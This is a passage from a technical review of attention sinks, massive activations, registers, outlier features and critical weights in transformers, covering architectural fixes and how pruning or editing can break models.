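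Registers also have to suit the model's position encoding. *ViT-5* reports that when a model rotates patch vectors according to their position, unrotated registers bias attention toward some positions. It therefore gives registers their own rotations.

### Which claims held up in other models

In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) tested five of the original claims on a wider range of models. The models included two hierarchical designs: PVT, which lowers the image resolution in stages, and Swin, which also limits attention to small windows.

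| Original claim | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Artifacts in attention maps are tokens with long vectors | Holds for the largest DINOv2; the next size tested also has artifacts on tokens of ordinary length |
| Large models develop such tokens | Holds, but several small models have them too |
| They arise where patches are redundant | Holds for standard models with clear outliers; weak in Swin, absent in PVT |
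| They hold little local and much global information | Holds for the largest DINOv2; mixed elsewhere |
| Registers remove artifacts without loss of performance | Holds for DINOv2, the only family tested with registers |

Darcet and colleagues had already reported outliers in the base sizes of OpenCLIP and DeiT-III, so the finding about small models is less of a correction than it seems. The results on information content are a more serious qualification. In the largest DINOv2, a probe recovered the position of 45% of ordinary patches but only 8% of outliers. In PVT, it recovered the position of 38% of ordinary patches and 100% of outliers, and outliers were also worse than ordinary patches for identifying the image's category.

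The definition of an outlier weakens some of these comparisons. Baxevanakis and colleagues counted the longest 2% of vectors in each model as outliers. The smallest DINOv2 has no separate group of long vectors, so its "outliers" are just the longest ordinary tokens.

A model with clean attention maps also may not base its summary of the image on the main object. In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) measured how often the patch most similar to the class token lies inside the box around the object. With registers, the share fell slightly, from 42.7% to 41.5% in a model trained on labels and from 39.8% to 37.6% in OpenCLIP. ResNet, an older convolutional network, scored 68.4%. They argue that the unusually long vectors are only a symptom of a wider tendency to represent the whole image through background patches. Baxevanakis and colleagues consider the cause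 of these outliers still unknown.

### Storage or constant bias

A probe can show that a token contains information, but not that the model uses it. Sun and colleagues (2024) tested whether DINOv2 models with four registers use the information in them. At the output of every layer, they replaced all the register vectors with their averages over 10,000 images. ImageNet accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points in all four model sizes. They concluded that registers act as learned biases, like the extra key and value they had added to each head of GPT-2.

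*Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (Parodi, Matelsky and Segado, 2026) extended the test to more tasks, more kinds of replacement and DINOv3, a newer model that also has four registers. The table shows the results, in percent, for the small version of each model.

| Register vectors | DINOv2, ImageNet | DINOv2, segmentation | DINOv3, ImageNet | DINOv3, segmentation |
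|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 67.3 | 71.3 | 62.0 | 78.5 |
| Set to zero | 48.4 | 61.7 | 25.4 | 47.6 |
| Set to their mean | 67.0 | 71.6 | 62.1 | 78.6 |
| Replaced with matched random noise | 67.0 | 71.5 | 62.0 | 78.6 |
| Taken from other images | 67.8 | 71.2 | 62.0 | 78.6 |

The models need plausible values in the registers, but for these tasks the values don't have to come from the image being processed. To check that the method can detect dependence on content, Parodi and colleagues also set the class token to its mean, and accuracy fell to 0.1%. That check is weak because the classifier reads the class token directly, so it received the same input for every image, but the results for registers don't depend on this check.

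These tests use only the class and patch tokens as output and leave out tasks that might need finer detail, such as generating images. In *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details*, Drexlin, Hense and Dippel (2026) trained decoders to rebuild images from DINOv2's output. Giving a decoder the four registers as well as all the patches lowered the pixel error by 3.3% and lowered FID, a measure of how much a set of images differs statistically from real ones, by 9.5%. When they kept the patches fixed and substituted registers from a recolored version of the image, the reconstruction's average color shifted towards that version's.

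The two sets of results are compatible. Registers contain information about the particular image, not only constants, and a component that reads them directly can use it. But DINOv2's own class and patch tokens hardly depend on that information in the tasks tested. The bias account therefore describes what registers do inside the model better than the storage account does.

In other models, some registers can store information while others act as sinks. *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (Starodubcev, Sudakov and colleagues, 2026) studied models that generate images by gradually removing noise. These models have no outlier patches, perhaps because every patch counts towards the training loss and none can be spared. Registers still improved the images, lowering FID from 7.39 to 5.30 in the base model after 200 passes through the training data. The image's category could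 be identified from some registers with about 90% accuracy, but with only about 2% accuracy from those with the longest vectors, which seemed to act purely as sinks. Designers can also assign registers a storage role, as in *VGGT-Ω* (2026), which uses them to exchange information between several input images.

### Moving the outliers without retraining

Jiang and colleagues traced the outliers in the base version of OpenCLIP to the feed-forward block of layer 6, where fewer than ten neurons were consistently very active on outlier patches. Similar neurons in earlier layers help to set off those in layer 6. As in LLaMA2-7B, the output weights of such neurons are largest in a few dimensions. The researchers used these "register neurons" to move the outliers in four steps:

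1. Run the model on a set of images and mark every patch whose vector exceeds a threshold length, 75 in OpenCLIP or 150 in DINOv2.
2. Average each feed-forward neuron's activation over the marked patches, using only the layers up to about where outliers form. Keep the most active neurons, 10 in OpenCLIP or 45 in DINOv2.
3. Add one token to the input, with all its values set to zero.
4. For each new image, find each register neuron's highest activation at any token, copy it to the added token and set the neuron to zero everywhere else.

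The rest of the model runs as before. The register neurons now write their large values into the added token, and attention in later layers concentrates there. The same method can put outliers on any chosen patches, including a heart-shaped group. Applying the method to random neurons did not move the outliers, even when the researchers gave those neurons the register neurons' activations.

The table compares three versions of the large DINOv2 model. The version with trained registers was trained separately, so small differences between it and the other two may be due to chance.

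| DINOv2 | ImageNet | Segmentation | Object discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| No registers | 86.3 | 48.2 | 32.2 |
| Four trained registers | 86.7 | 49.1 | 56.2 |
| One register added without training | 86.3 | 49.1 | 53.8 |

OpenCLIP kept its accuracy of 71.3% at classifying images by matching them to written category names when Jiang and colleagues moved the activity of its register neurons to an added token. When they instead set those neurons to zero without moving the activity, accuracy fell to 55.6%. It returned to 71.3% when they gave each attention head an extra key and value, fixed at the added token's averages over 1,000 images. For this task, the model therefore needs somewhere to direct its attention, but the content there can be the same for every image, which supports the bias account.

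Moving the outliers preserves their large values, their tendency to attract attention and most of their information about the image. In DINOv2, a probe identified ImageNet categories from the added token with 84.5% accuracy, the same as from the original outliers. But the computation still changes, because former outlier patches keep their own local content and one token replaces what may have been several outliers. Softmax adds up the attention that several sinks receive, so merging them could change their total share. Spreading the register neurons over as many as five added tokens barely changed the direction of what these tokens contributed to the others, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.985. However, cosine similarity ignores size, so it would not reveal a change in the strength of that contribution.

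The performance tests could miss other changes. The DINOv2 scores for ImageNet and segmentation come from new classifiers trained for each version, which can compensate for small shifts in the model's vectors. The OpenCLIP test avoids this problem because it uses no new classifier. In LLaVA-Llama-3-8B, a model that answers questions about images, the average score on eight benchmarks stayed at 46.2, while individual scores changed by −0.5 to +0.8 points. An unchanged average can hide new errors if they are offset by new correct answers. Jiang and colleagues also did not test further training after the edit, or image reconstruction, where Drexlin and colleagues found that register content matters.

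The location of the outliers matters as much as their presence. CLIP, the OpenAI model on which OpenCLIP is based, can misclassify an object if someone writes a misleading word on it. Jiang and colleagues moved the outliers onto the patches that contained the writing, and the success rate of these attacks fell from 50.5% to 7.5%. The edit changed about 0.02% of the model's neurons. It worked because outlier patches lose their local content. Moving the outliers onto other patches could therefore hide a part of the image that the model needs, and benchmarks that rarely depend on that part might not reveal the loss.

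## Training models that do not need them

Language models can train well with few or none of these features if they are designed to do the same jobs in another way. Su and colleagues sort the substitutes for attention sinks into gates, modified softmax functions and learned biases. Other methods change the normalization, the optimizer or the training loss. Most of them remove some features and leave others.

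| Change made before training | Job it takes over | Attention sinks | Massive activations | Outlier features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra learned key and value in each head | Holding spare attention, adding a constant | Move to the extra key | Gone in a small GPT-2 | Unknown |
| Learned sink in the softmax (GPT-OSS) | Holding spare attention | Gone from real tokens | Disputed | Remain |
| Gate on each head's output (Qwen3-Next) | Turning a head down | Mostly gone | Gone or much smaller | Remain |
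| Gate after normalization | Rescaling a token's vector | Not tested alone | Not tested alone | Much smaller |
| Extra normalization of each block's output | None; it limits what a block can write | Remain | Much smaller | Unknown |
| Dynamic tanh instead of RMSNorm | None; it stops one entry from shrinking the rest | Remain | Much smaller | Much smaller |
| Outlier-safe pretraining | None; it treats all dimensions alike | Unknown | Gone | Gone |

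### A learned sink

An extra key and value in each head, both learned, can replace the first token as the place for spare attention. Let $s_{ij} = q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$ be the ordinary attention scores, $v'$ the extra value and $s'_i$ the score of the extra key. The head's output is then

$$o_i = \frac{e^{s'_i}\,v' + \sum_{j\le i} e^{s_{ij}}\,v_j}{e^{s'_i} + \sum_{j\le i} e^{s_{ij}}}.$$

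This is the design of the small GPT-2 that developed no massive activations. Gu and colleagues' extra key with a value of zero is the special case $v' = 0$. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models simplify the design further and replace the extra score with one learned number $b$ per head:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b} + \sum_{m\le i} e^{s_{im}}}.$$

The weights on real tokens can now sum to less than one. If 1,000 tokens all score 0 and $b$ is 11.5, they receive 1% of the attention in total. If one of them scores 15 instead, it receives 97%. The number $b$ is the same for every text, but the queries still determine how much a head passes on. The formula becomes softmax-1 when $b$ is fixed at 0.

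The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI trained the two models on trillions of tokens. There is no published counterpart with ordinary softmax, so we cannot use GPT-OSS to measure the drawbacks of a learned sink.

The survey *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) found a value of 43,008 in a hidden layer of gpt-oss-20b, about 7,200 times the median for the same token. This casts doubt on the finding by Qiu and colleagues (2026) that GPT-OSS has no massive activations. Qiu and colleagues averaged over layers for their plots, but averaging cannot easily explain the difference, because the values in the survey stay high over many layers. The survey does not identify which tokens have these values. Kaul and colleagues' models with softmax-1 and Adam also kept strong outliers at the first token, so a learned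 sink may not be enough to prevent massive activations.

Clipped softmax, an earlier method from Bondarenko and colleagues, stretches the attention weights slightly and cuts off the excess, so a weight can be exactly zero. *Is It a Free Lunch for Removing Outliers during Pretraining?* (2024) reports that the original version did not work for models that predict the next token, and presents a modified version that does.

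### Gates on attention

A gate scales a head's output directly. If $o_i$ is the output for token $i$, $\tilde h_i$ the token's normalized vector and $W_g$ a learned matrix, the gated output is

$$o'_i = \sigma(W_g\,\tilde h_i)\odot o_i,$$

where the sigmoid function $\sigma$ gives numbers between 0 and 1. To pass on 1% of the output, the gate needs an input of −4.6.

In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared about 30 variants. Their larger model has 15 billion weights, of which each token uses 2.5 billion, because it is a mixture of experts, in which a token passes through only a few of many small feed-forward networks. After training on 400 billion tokens, this model had a perplexity of 6.026 without gates. A gate for every dimension of every head lowered that to 5.761, and one gate per head, which added only 1.6 million weights, lowered it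 to 5.792. Adding 400 million weights in extra experts instead lowered it only to 5.964. In a standard model with 1.7 billion weights, trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, gates lowered perplexity by less, from 6.180 to 6.130.

With gates, the average share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. The gates also made training more stable. A deeper model with 1.7 billion weights diverged at a learning rate of 0.008 without them, but trained normally with them.

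The better perplexity does not prove that sinks are harmful. Without a gate, the value and output matrices of a head act as one linear map, and the gate puts a nonlinear step between them. Qiu and colleagues (2025) credit part of the gain to this step. Sun and colleagues (2026) found almost no gain when they added gates to their 7B model. Their results also show which kind of gate can replace a sink:

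| Change to the 7B model | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Gate per dimension, set by the token's current vector | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Gate per head, set by the token's current vector | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| One gate for all heads, set by the token's current vector | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
| Gate per dimension, the same for every token | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
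| Gate set by the token's position | 10.1 | 41.1% | 1,755 |
| Gate set by the token's embedding | 10.0 | 31.1% | 1,966 |
| Extra normalization after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| The same, with input normalization only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Dynamic tanh instead of RMSNorm | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

A gate replaces most sinks only if it responds to the token's current vector and acts on each head separately. This fits the no-op account, in which different heads need to switch off at different moments.

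A gate's effect also depends on its position. A gate on the value vectors depends on the token a head attends to, not the token receiving the output. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites an ablation in which such a gate cut the largest activation from 1,053 to 125 but left 29.7% of attention on the first token. Someone editing a model therefore cannot infer from small activations that it has no sinks.

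Smaller heads also reduce sinks, but they give the model no new way to lower a head's output. When Sun and colleagues cut each head from 128 dimensions to 8 and raised the number of heads from 32 to 512, the share of heads with a sink fell to 11.0%, but perplexity worsened from 10.1 to 10.7.

### Extra normalization and gates after it

Massive activations need a block that can write a very large value. Extra output normalization, often called sandwich normalization, prevents this by rescaling each update before the model adds it:

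$$h_{i+1} = h_i + \mathrm{RMSNorm}\big(F_i(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h_i))\big).$$

If we ignore the learned gains, no entry of a normalized vector with 4,096 dimensions can exceed 64, so reaching 3,818 would take about 60 blocks, each adding the maximum to the same dimension. In the 7B model, the largest activation fell to 520 and perplexity improved slightly, but the attention sinks remained.

Learned gains can undo this limit. Google's Gemma 3 models also normalize the output of each block, yet Chen, Tian and colleagues measured a value of 696,320, the largest in their survey, in the version with 27 billion weights. Extra normalization made large spikes unnecessary in the 7B experiment, but an editor can't assume that a model with this design has none.

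For outlier features, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested two substitutes. The first, PreAffine, multiplies each dimension by a learned number before normalization:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(\lambda \odot h).$$

PreAffine moves the outlier from the activations into the weights, so a dimension with an ordinary value can still act as an outlier inside the normalization step. In one model, the multiplier for dimension 1326 reached 7.19, while the gain after normalization was 0.06.

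The second, GatedNorm, gives the model a direct way to rescale its normalized vector $y$:

$$y' = \sigma\big(W_2\,\mathrm{SiLU}(W_1 y)\big)\odot y,$$

where $W_1$ reduces the vector to, for instance, 16 numbers and $W_2$ expands it again. The researchers added both methods to models that already had gated attention. In their 2B model, the largest activation was 2,800 with gated attention alone, 640 with PreAffine and 430 with GatedNorm. The loss improved slightly, from 1.957 to 1.954 and 1.951. In a mixture of experts with about 25 billion weights, trained on 500 billion tokens, GatedNorm raised the average score on 11 benchmarks from 52.7 to 54.8. It slowed the 2B model by about 5% and the larger one by less than 3%.

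Removing the outliers probably does not explain the better scores. A version of GatedNorm with a single gate for the whole vector reduced outlier features about as much, but the model performed roughly the same as one without GatedNorm.

### Optimizers and penalties that prevent outliers

Instead of replacing a function, a designer can remove what causes large values to concentrate in a few dimensions. *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) combines three such changes: training with the optimizer Muon instead of Adam, using a single learned gain in each RMSNorm, and adding a learned projection that spreads out large values from the embeddings.

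Muon updates a weight matrix as a whole. If its running average of gradients factors as $M = U\Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ contain perpendicular directions and $\Sigma$ their strengths, Muon moves the weights roughly in proportion to $UV^\top$. Rotating the residual stream with a matrix $R$ changes the average to $RM$ and the update to $RUV^\top$, so the update rotates too and, unlike Adam, Muon gives no dimension a special status.

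Park and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion weights on 1 trillion tokens. Its excess kurtosis, which is zero for a bell curve, was 0.04, compared with 1,818.56 for a standard model, and training took 2% more compute. Kurtosis near zero is strong evidence against massive activations and outlier features, but it does not measure attention, so sinks could remain. The result also comes from using all three changes together. Kaul and colleagues had found that learned gains for each dimension brought outliers back even with a suitable optimizer, so just replacing Adam may not be enough.

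A penalty in the training loss can also keep activations small. *TWEO* reports that one such term cut the largest values from over 10,000 to below 20, with performance comparable to a standard model's. *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* (2025) changes the architecture instead. The model's feed-forward blocks used a function that grows with the square of its input, which makes spikes possible. Even so, in a run of 420 billion tokens, the model's kurtosis stayed orders of magnitude below that of a Llama-style model, so quadratic growth does not necessarily cause spikes.

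### Why two studies disagree about dynamic tanh

For each entry $x$ of a vector, dynamic tanh computes

$$\mathrm{DyT}(x) = \gamma\tanh(\alpha x) + \beta,$$

where $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are learned. Unlike RMSNorm, it gives outliers no way to rescale the rest of a vector, so it should hurt models that need this. Two studies from 2026 tested it and reached opposite results.

| | Sun and colleagues | Qiu and colleagues |
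|---|---|---|
| Model size | 7 billion weights | 2 billion weights |
| Training text | 100 billion tokens | 120 billion tokens |
| Learning rate with RMSNorm | 0.0003 | 0.0043 |
| Learning rate with dynamic tanh | 0.0003 | 0.0005 |
| Perplexity with RMSNorm | 10.1 | 7.1 (loss 1.964) |
| Perplexity with dynamic tanh | 10.0 | 9.2 (loss 2.216) |

Perplexities from different texts are not comparable, so only the change within each study matters. Qiu and colleagues report a loss increase of 0.259, but the two values differ by 0.252. The reported number matches the gap to their model with gated attention. Sun and colleagues' settings are also inconsistent, since the 5,000 steps of 2 million tokens they list would total only 10 billion tokens.

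Learning rates best explain why the two studies got different results. Dynamic tanh worked at similar rates in both. The 7B model with RMSNorm gained almost nothing from a higher rate, so training it at the same rate as the dynamic tanh model did not put it at a disadvantage. The 2B model with RMSNorm trained at a much higher rate than its dynamic tanh counterpart, which may account for some or all of its advantage.

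Other results from Qiu and colleagues support this reading. Once they added gated attention, dynamic tanh trained best at 0.002, and the gap to the corresponding RMSNorm model shrank to 0.084. Adding another gate after dynamic tanh reduced it to 0.018. But the gates also restore the ability to rescale, so these runs cannot separate the two explanations. Training the standard 2B model at 0.0005 would separate them, but neither study includes that run. Owen and colleagues' model with a billion weights lost only 0.4 points of accuracy, which is closer to the 7B result.

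The two papers' conclusions differ but conflict less than their wording suggests. Qiu and colleagues call rescaling by outliers "essential" to training. Their claim is about the rescaling, which they themselves supply with gates instead of outliers. Sun and colleagues call the overlap of sinks and massive activations "incidental", meaning that the two need not occur together and that a model can do without either.

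The findings conflict over whether a model needs to rescale its vectors during normalization. The 7B model with dynamic tanh could not do this, yet it predicted as well as the standard model. It kept its attention sinks, however, so its heads could still scale their outputs. The 7B result adds to the evidence that rescaling in normalization is not essential, though the 2B runs suggest that it helps a model tolerate high learning rates. There is better evidence that models need some way to turn down attention heads, since the sinks disappeared when suitable gates were available and survived most other changes.

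### An outlier inside a protected channel

In Vemula's two-channel experiment, the blocks work mainly in a scratch channel $D$, which they can both write to and erase. They can add to the protected answer channel $C$ but not overwrite it:

$$C_\ell = C_{\ell-1} + c_\ell\,P(D_\ell).$$

Here $c_\ell$ is a gate between 0 and 1, and $P$ is a learned map. Vemula reasoned that if massive activations exist only because one stream must serve as both workspace and answer, the protected channel should stay free of them. But in the larger model an outlier reappeared in that channel. It was 7 times the median dimension and 3.4 times larger at the first token than on average.

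A simpler possible explanation is that the model copied the protected channel's outlier from the scratch channel. Both outliers were in dimension 22, and the map $P$ starts out as the identity, so the protected channel begins as a sum of copies of the scratch channel. Vemula did not delete the outlier from the protected channel alone, which would have shown whether predictions depend on it.

A stronger penalty on adding to the protected channel made dimension 22 the largest in 96% of layers, up from 58%. Vemula takes this as a sign that the model relies on the feature, but a channel that changes less often will keep the same largest dimension for more layers, whatever that dimension does. The penalty also raised the concentration at the first token from 3.4 to 4.7, which less frequent changes to the channel do not explain.

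The experiment also does not remove the most likely reason the models need massive activations. Both models use softmax attention without a gate or learned sink, so their heads still have to put spare attention somewhere, and a separate channel for the answer does not change that. The result counts against the idea that massive activations come from a conflict between workspace and answer, but not against the substitutes that act on attention.

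### Recent open models

Most recent open models still have massive activations. Chen, Tian and colleagues ran 24 models from eight families on 5,000 texts and found massive activations in 20, using thresholds of 100 in magnitude and 1,000 times the median. The count may be slightly high, because the reported values for two of the 20, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3.5-27B, are below the required ratio. The table shows a selection of the models.

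| Model | Largest value reported | Multiple of the median | Massive activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 696,320 | 22,300 | yes |
| Gemma-2-27B | 157,696 | 1,300 | yes |
| gpt-oss-20b | 43,008 | 7,200 | yes |
| Qwen3-32B | 35,328 | 2,800 | yes |
| Ling-mini, after 20 trillion tokens | 10,240 | 7,800 | yes |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1,512 | 2,600 | yes |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 956 | 280 | no |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 132 | 180 | no |

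Model family affects the values more than model size does. Values rose from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, then fell sharply in Qwen3.5. They also rose from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3. The two models with "A3B" in their names are mixtures of experts, and their largest values were 23 and 14 times smaller than those of standard models of similar size. Differences in training could also explain these gaps, since the survey compares finished models. Further training on instructions left the high values in the middle layers almost unchanged, so editors can expect them in chat models as well as base models.

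Among larger models, Qiu and colleagues found sinks, massive activations and outlier features together in DeepSeek-V3, but Qwen3-Next has weaker sinks and no massive activations.

In Gemma 4, a released model, sinks on image tokens persist without massive activations. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026), which examines models that process both images and text, reports that the residual vectors of these sinks stay within a factor of two of the median length in every layer and that their value vectors have ordinary sizes. A search for long residual vectors or short value vectors would therefore miss them. In later layers, they can be identified by the direction of their keys, which resembles that of the sink in the text. These measurements do not rule out massive activations on Gemma 4's text tokens.

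### Dependence in finished models

A model that has learned to rely on an artifact may still need it, even if another model can be trained from the start with a substitute. The 7B model with extra normalization predicted slightly better than its standard counterpart, and its largest activation was about one-seventh as large. But LLaMA2-7B, a model of the same size and similar design, fails completely when its massive activations are set to zero. Its later layers learned their weights with those activations present, and those weights stay the same when the activations are removed.

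Adding a gate or a learned sink to LLaMA2-7B would not by itself make the deletion safe, because the model's other parts were not trained to use it. The replacement must supply what later layers already depend on, as the average values did in LLaMA2-7B and the fixed key and value did in OpenCLIP. Otherwise, the model needs further training to adapt. BERT adapted this way when researchers disabled its outlier dimensions before fine-tuning.

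## Pruning

The safety of pruning depends on the score used to choose which parts of a model to remove. Most scores average over many tokens and can overlook a part that matters only at the first token. Removing a single weight that helps create a massive activation in Llama-7B raises perplexity from 5.67 to 1,211. Removing heads that attend mostly to a sink does much less harm on multiple-choice tests but can ruin a model's arithmetic.

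### How pruning methods score importance

The simplest way to score a weight is by its size. Magnitude pruning sets the smallest weights to zero, so it rarely removes the weights that create massive activations, which are among the larger ones.

Wanda, a widely used method from 2023, also considers the inputs that a weight multiplies. Myrzakhan, Li and colleagues (2026), who build on it in *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models*, write its score as

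$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\cdot\lVert X_{\cdot j}\rVert_2,$$

where $W_{ij}$ connects input $j$ to output $i$, and $X_{\cdot j}$ lists the values of input $j$ at every token in a sample of text. For each output, Wanda sets the lowest-scoring weights to zero.

One very large input value can dominate Wanda's score. If an input is 1,000 at the first token and zero at the other 2,047, its norm is 1,000, while an input that equals 1 at every token has a norm of only 45. Wanda should therefore keep the output weights of neurons that respond very strongly to the first token. But it could remove the weights through which attention heads read a massive activation, unless those weights are large, because it measures inputs after normalization. In LLaMA2-7B, a massive activation in dimension 2533 reaches attention as a value of only about 1.26. Over 2,048 tokens, this adds only as much to the norm as a value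 of 0.028 at every token.

SparseGPT, another common method, estimates how much removing a weight would change a layer's output and adjusts the remaining weights to compensate. It scores each weight by $w_m^2/[H^{-1}]_{mm}$, where $w_m$ is the weight and the matrix $H$ summarizes the layer's inputs.

For a head or layer, the most direct score is the loss of accuracy after zeroing it. ShortGPT uses a cheaper score for layers, which Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) compare with their own method in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*. If $h_i$ and $h_{i+1}$ are a token's vectors before and after layer $i$, the score is

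$$\mathrm{BI}_i = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{h_i\cdot h_{i+1}}{\lVert h_i\rVert\,\lVert h_{i+1}\rVert}\right],$$

averaged over tokens and texts. A layer that barely turns the vectors scores close to zero and is a candidate for removal. But a layer that creates a massive activation may turn only the first token's vector sharply. Even a turn of 90 degrees at one token adds just 0.0005 to the average over 2,000 tokens.

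When Sok and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers with ShortGPT, Gemma-3-12B's perplexity rose from 10 to more than 300 million, and Llama-3.1-8B's rose from 7.7 to 7,211. Losing the layer that produces the massive activation could cause these increases, but the experiment doesn't isolate that cause. In Llama-3.1-8B, all six methods they tried at this ratio raised perplexity above 1,000.

### One weight in Llama-7B

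Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) described these critical weights in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*. Their search relies on the last step of a feed-forward block, which multiplies the neurons' values $x_k$ by output weights:

$$y_j = \sum_k W_{jk}\,x_k.$$

If one $x_k$ and one $W_{jk}$ are both far larger than the others, their product accounts for nearly all of $y_j$. The researchers ran a single prompt through Llama-7B and recorded the largest value entering and leaving this step in every layer. Both values spiked in the third layer, the input at neuron 7003 and the output at dimension 3968, which pointed to the weight in row 3968 and column 7003. In models with several such weights, they set each one to zero as they found it and repeated the search until the spikes had mostly disappeared.

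In LLaMA2-7B, the search finds a super weight at row 2533, column 7890. Dimension 2533 holds one of the model's massive activations, and both Li and colleagues and Mao and colleagues later identified neuron 7890 by other methods. Most of the models Yu and colleagues examined have three or fewer super weights, but Phi-3-mini has six. Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions did not move its super weights.

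The table shows how removing weights affected Llama-7B. The last row shows a test of whether the super weight matters only because it creates the massive activation.

| Change to Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tests | WikiText perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.11% | 5.67 |
| Remove the super weight | 35.14% | 1,211 |
| Remove the 7,000 largest other weights | 69.22% | 6.08 |
| Remove the super weight, restore the massive activation | 50.09% | 721 |

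Without the super weight, the model favored common function words and punctuation. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with a probability of 81.4%, while the damaged model's top prediction was "the", at 9.0%.

Removing the super weight shrank the massive activation by 75%, so other weights must supply the rest.

Yu and colleagues calculated that restoring the activation recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy. That figure may be too high, because on two of the seven tests the reported scores after restoration match the unmodified model's to two decimal places, which suggests a copying error. The other five tests give a recovery of about 31%. The researchers conclude that the weight also matters at other tokens, because it feeds the same dimension at every token. Recovery may instead have been incomplete because they restored only one value. If Llama-7B has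 a second spike token, as LLaMA2-7B does, the activation at that token would have remained weakened.

Attention sinks survived the removal, which Yu and colleagues had not expected. Normalization may explain this, since a spike at a quarter of its original size can still dominate the first token's vector and keep its key nearly constant. Finding sinks in a pruned model therefore doesn't prove that the model still works.

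Further training can make up for the missing weight. In the forum post *Superweight Surgery*, a small trained patch to one row of weights in OLMo-1B recovered about 93% of the lost performance. The patch did not simply relearn the original value.

### Size alone does not identify critical weights

In July 2026, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag published a replication, *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*. They zeroed weights at known super-weight positions in five models and the two largest weights in five others. The table shows all five models from the first group and three from the second. ARC-Easy is a test of school science questions, each with four possible answers.

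| Model | Weights zeroed | Perplexity | ARC-Easy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 super weights | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 super weights | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 super weights | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 super weight | 8.08 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 super weights | 7.44 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |
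| Llama-3.2-3B | 2 largest weights | 9.51 → 9.51 | 74.5% → 74.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 2 largest weights | 12.21 → 12.21 | 76.8% → 76.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 2 largest weights | 24.08 → 24.04 | 85.9% → 85.8% |

A large weight is evidently not always critical. Removing the largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct had no effect, even though they reach 1.20, compared with 0.83 in OLMo-1B.

Subramanian and colleagues also conclude that some models have no super weights, but their experiment cannot show this because they did not search the second group for activation spikes. Llama-3.2-3B gives good reason to doubt the conclusion. It failed when Owen and colleagues zeroed its massive activations, so the weights that produce those activations must matter, at least collectively. Gemma-2-9B may be a real exception, since it tolerated the same change well.

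An activation spike is not enough to show that a model depends on a weight. Wesel (2025), in the company blog post *Language models are getting harder to kill*, applied the spike search to several mixture-of-experts models and found candidate weights in all of them. Only the Qwen3 model stopped producing coherent text when Wesel zeroed the candidates. Some spikes also appeared with one demonstration prompt but disappeared in the average over 100 varied prompts. The search can narrow billions of weights down to a few, but anyone editing the model still has to remove each candidate and test the result.

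Retraining only the large weights can also do harm. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only the largest 100 to 8,192 weights of OLMo-1B, accuracy on ARC-Easy fell from 60.65% to about 25%, no better than guessing. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same kind of matrix instead raised accuracy from 60.65% to 64.18%, although they ran this comparison only once. Most of the weights in the larger sets cannot be super weights in the original sense, so the result is a warning about large weights in general.

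### Critical experts

In a mixture of experts, pruning can remove whole experts. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, found that very few experts create the massive activations. Qwen3-30B-A3B has three such experts among its 6,144, one in each of three consecutive early layers. The router, which assigns tokens to experts, scores all three exceptionally high for the first token, and each adds to that token's massive activation. Disabling all three eliminated the massive activations and reduced attention to the first token by around 90% across layers.

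| Model | Experts disabled | WikiText perplexity | Average on reasoning and coding tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 | 8.70 → 59.86 | 69.37% → 4.02% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 | 3.33 → 5.18 | 75.64% → 1.81% |

Disabling the same number of random experts lowered the averages by at most 0.4 points.

The DeepSeek-R1 result shows that perplexity can understate the damage from pruning. Perplexity rose from 3.33 to 5.18, which suggests moderate damage, but the model could no longer solve a single problem from the AIME mathematics competitions. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts each next token after correct text, whereas a model writing a long solution must build on its own output. After pruning, nearly every answer to the Math-500 problems became repetitive and continued to the length limit.

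Wesel's critical weights in the Qwen3 model lie in the same three experts, so zeroing one weight in each is enough to make the model's text incoherent. Zeroing them also reduced attention to the first token. In Llama-7B, the attention sinks persisted, perhaps because a quarter of the spike remained.

### Heads that attend mostly to a sink

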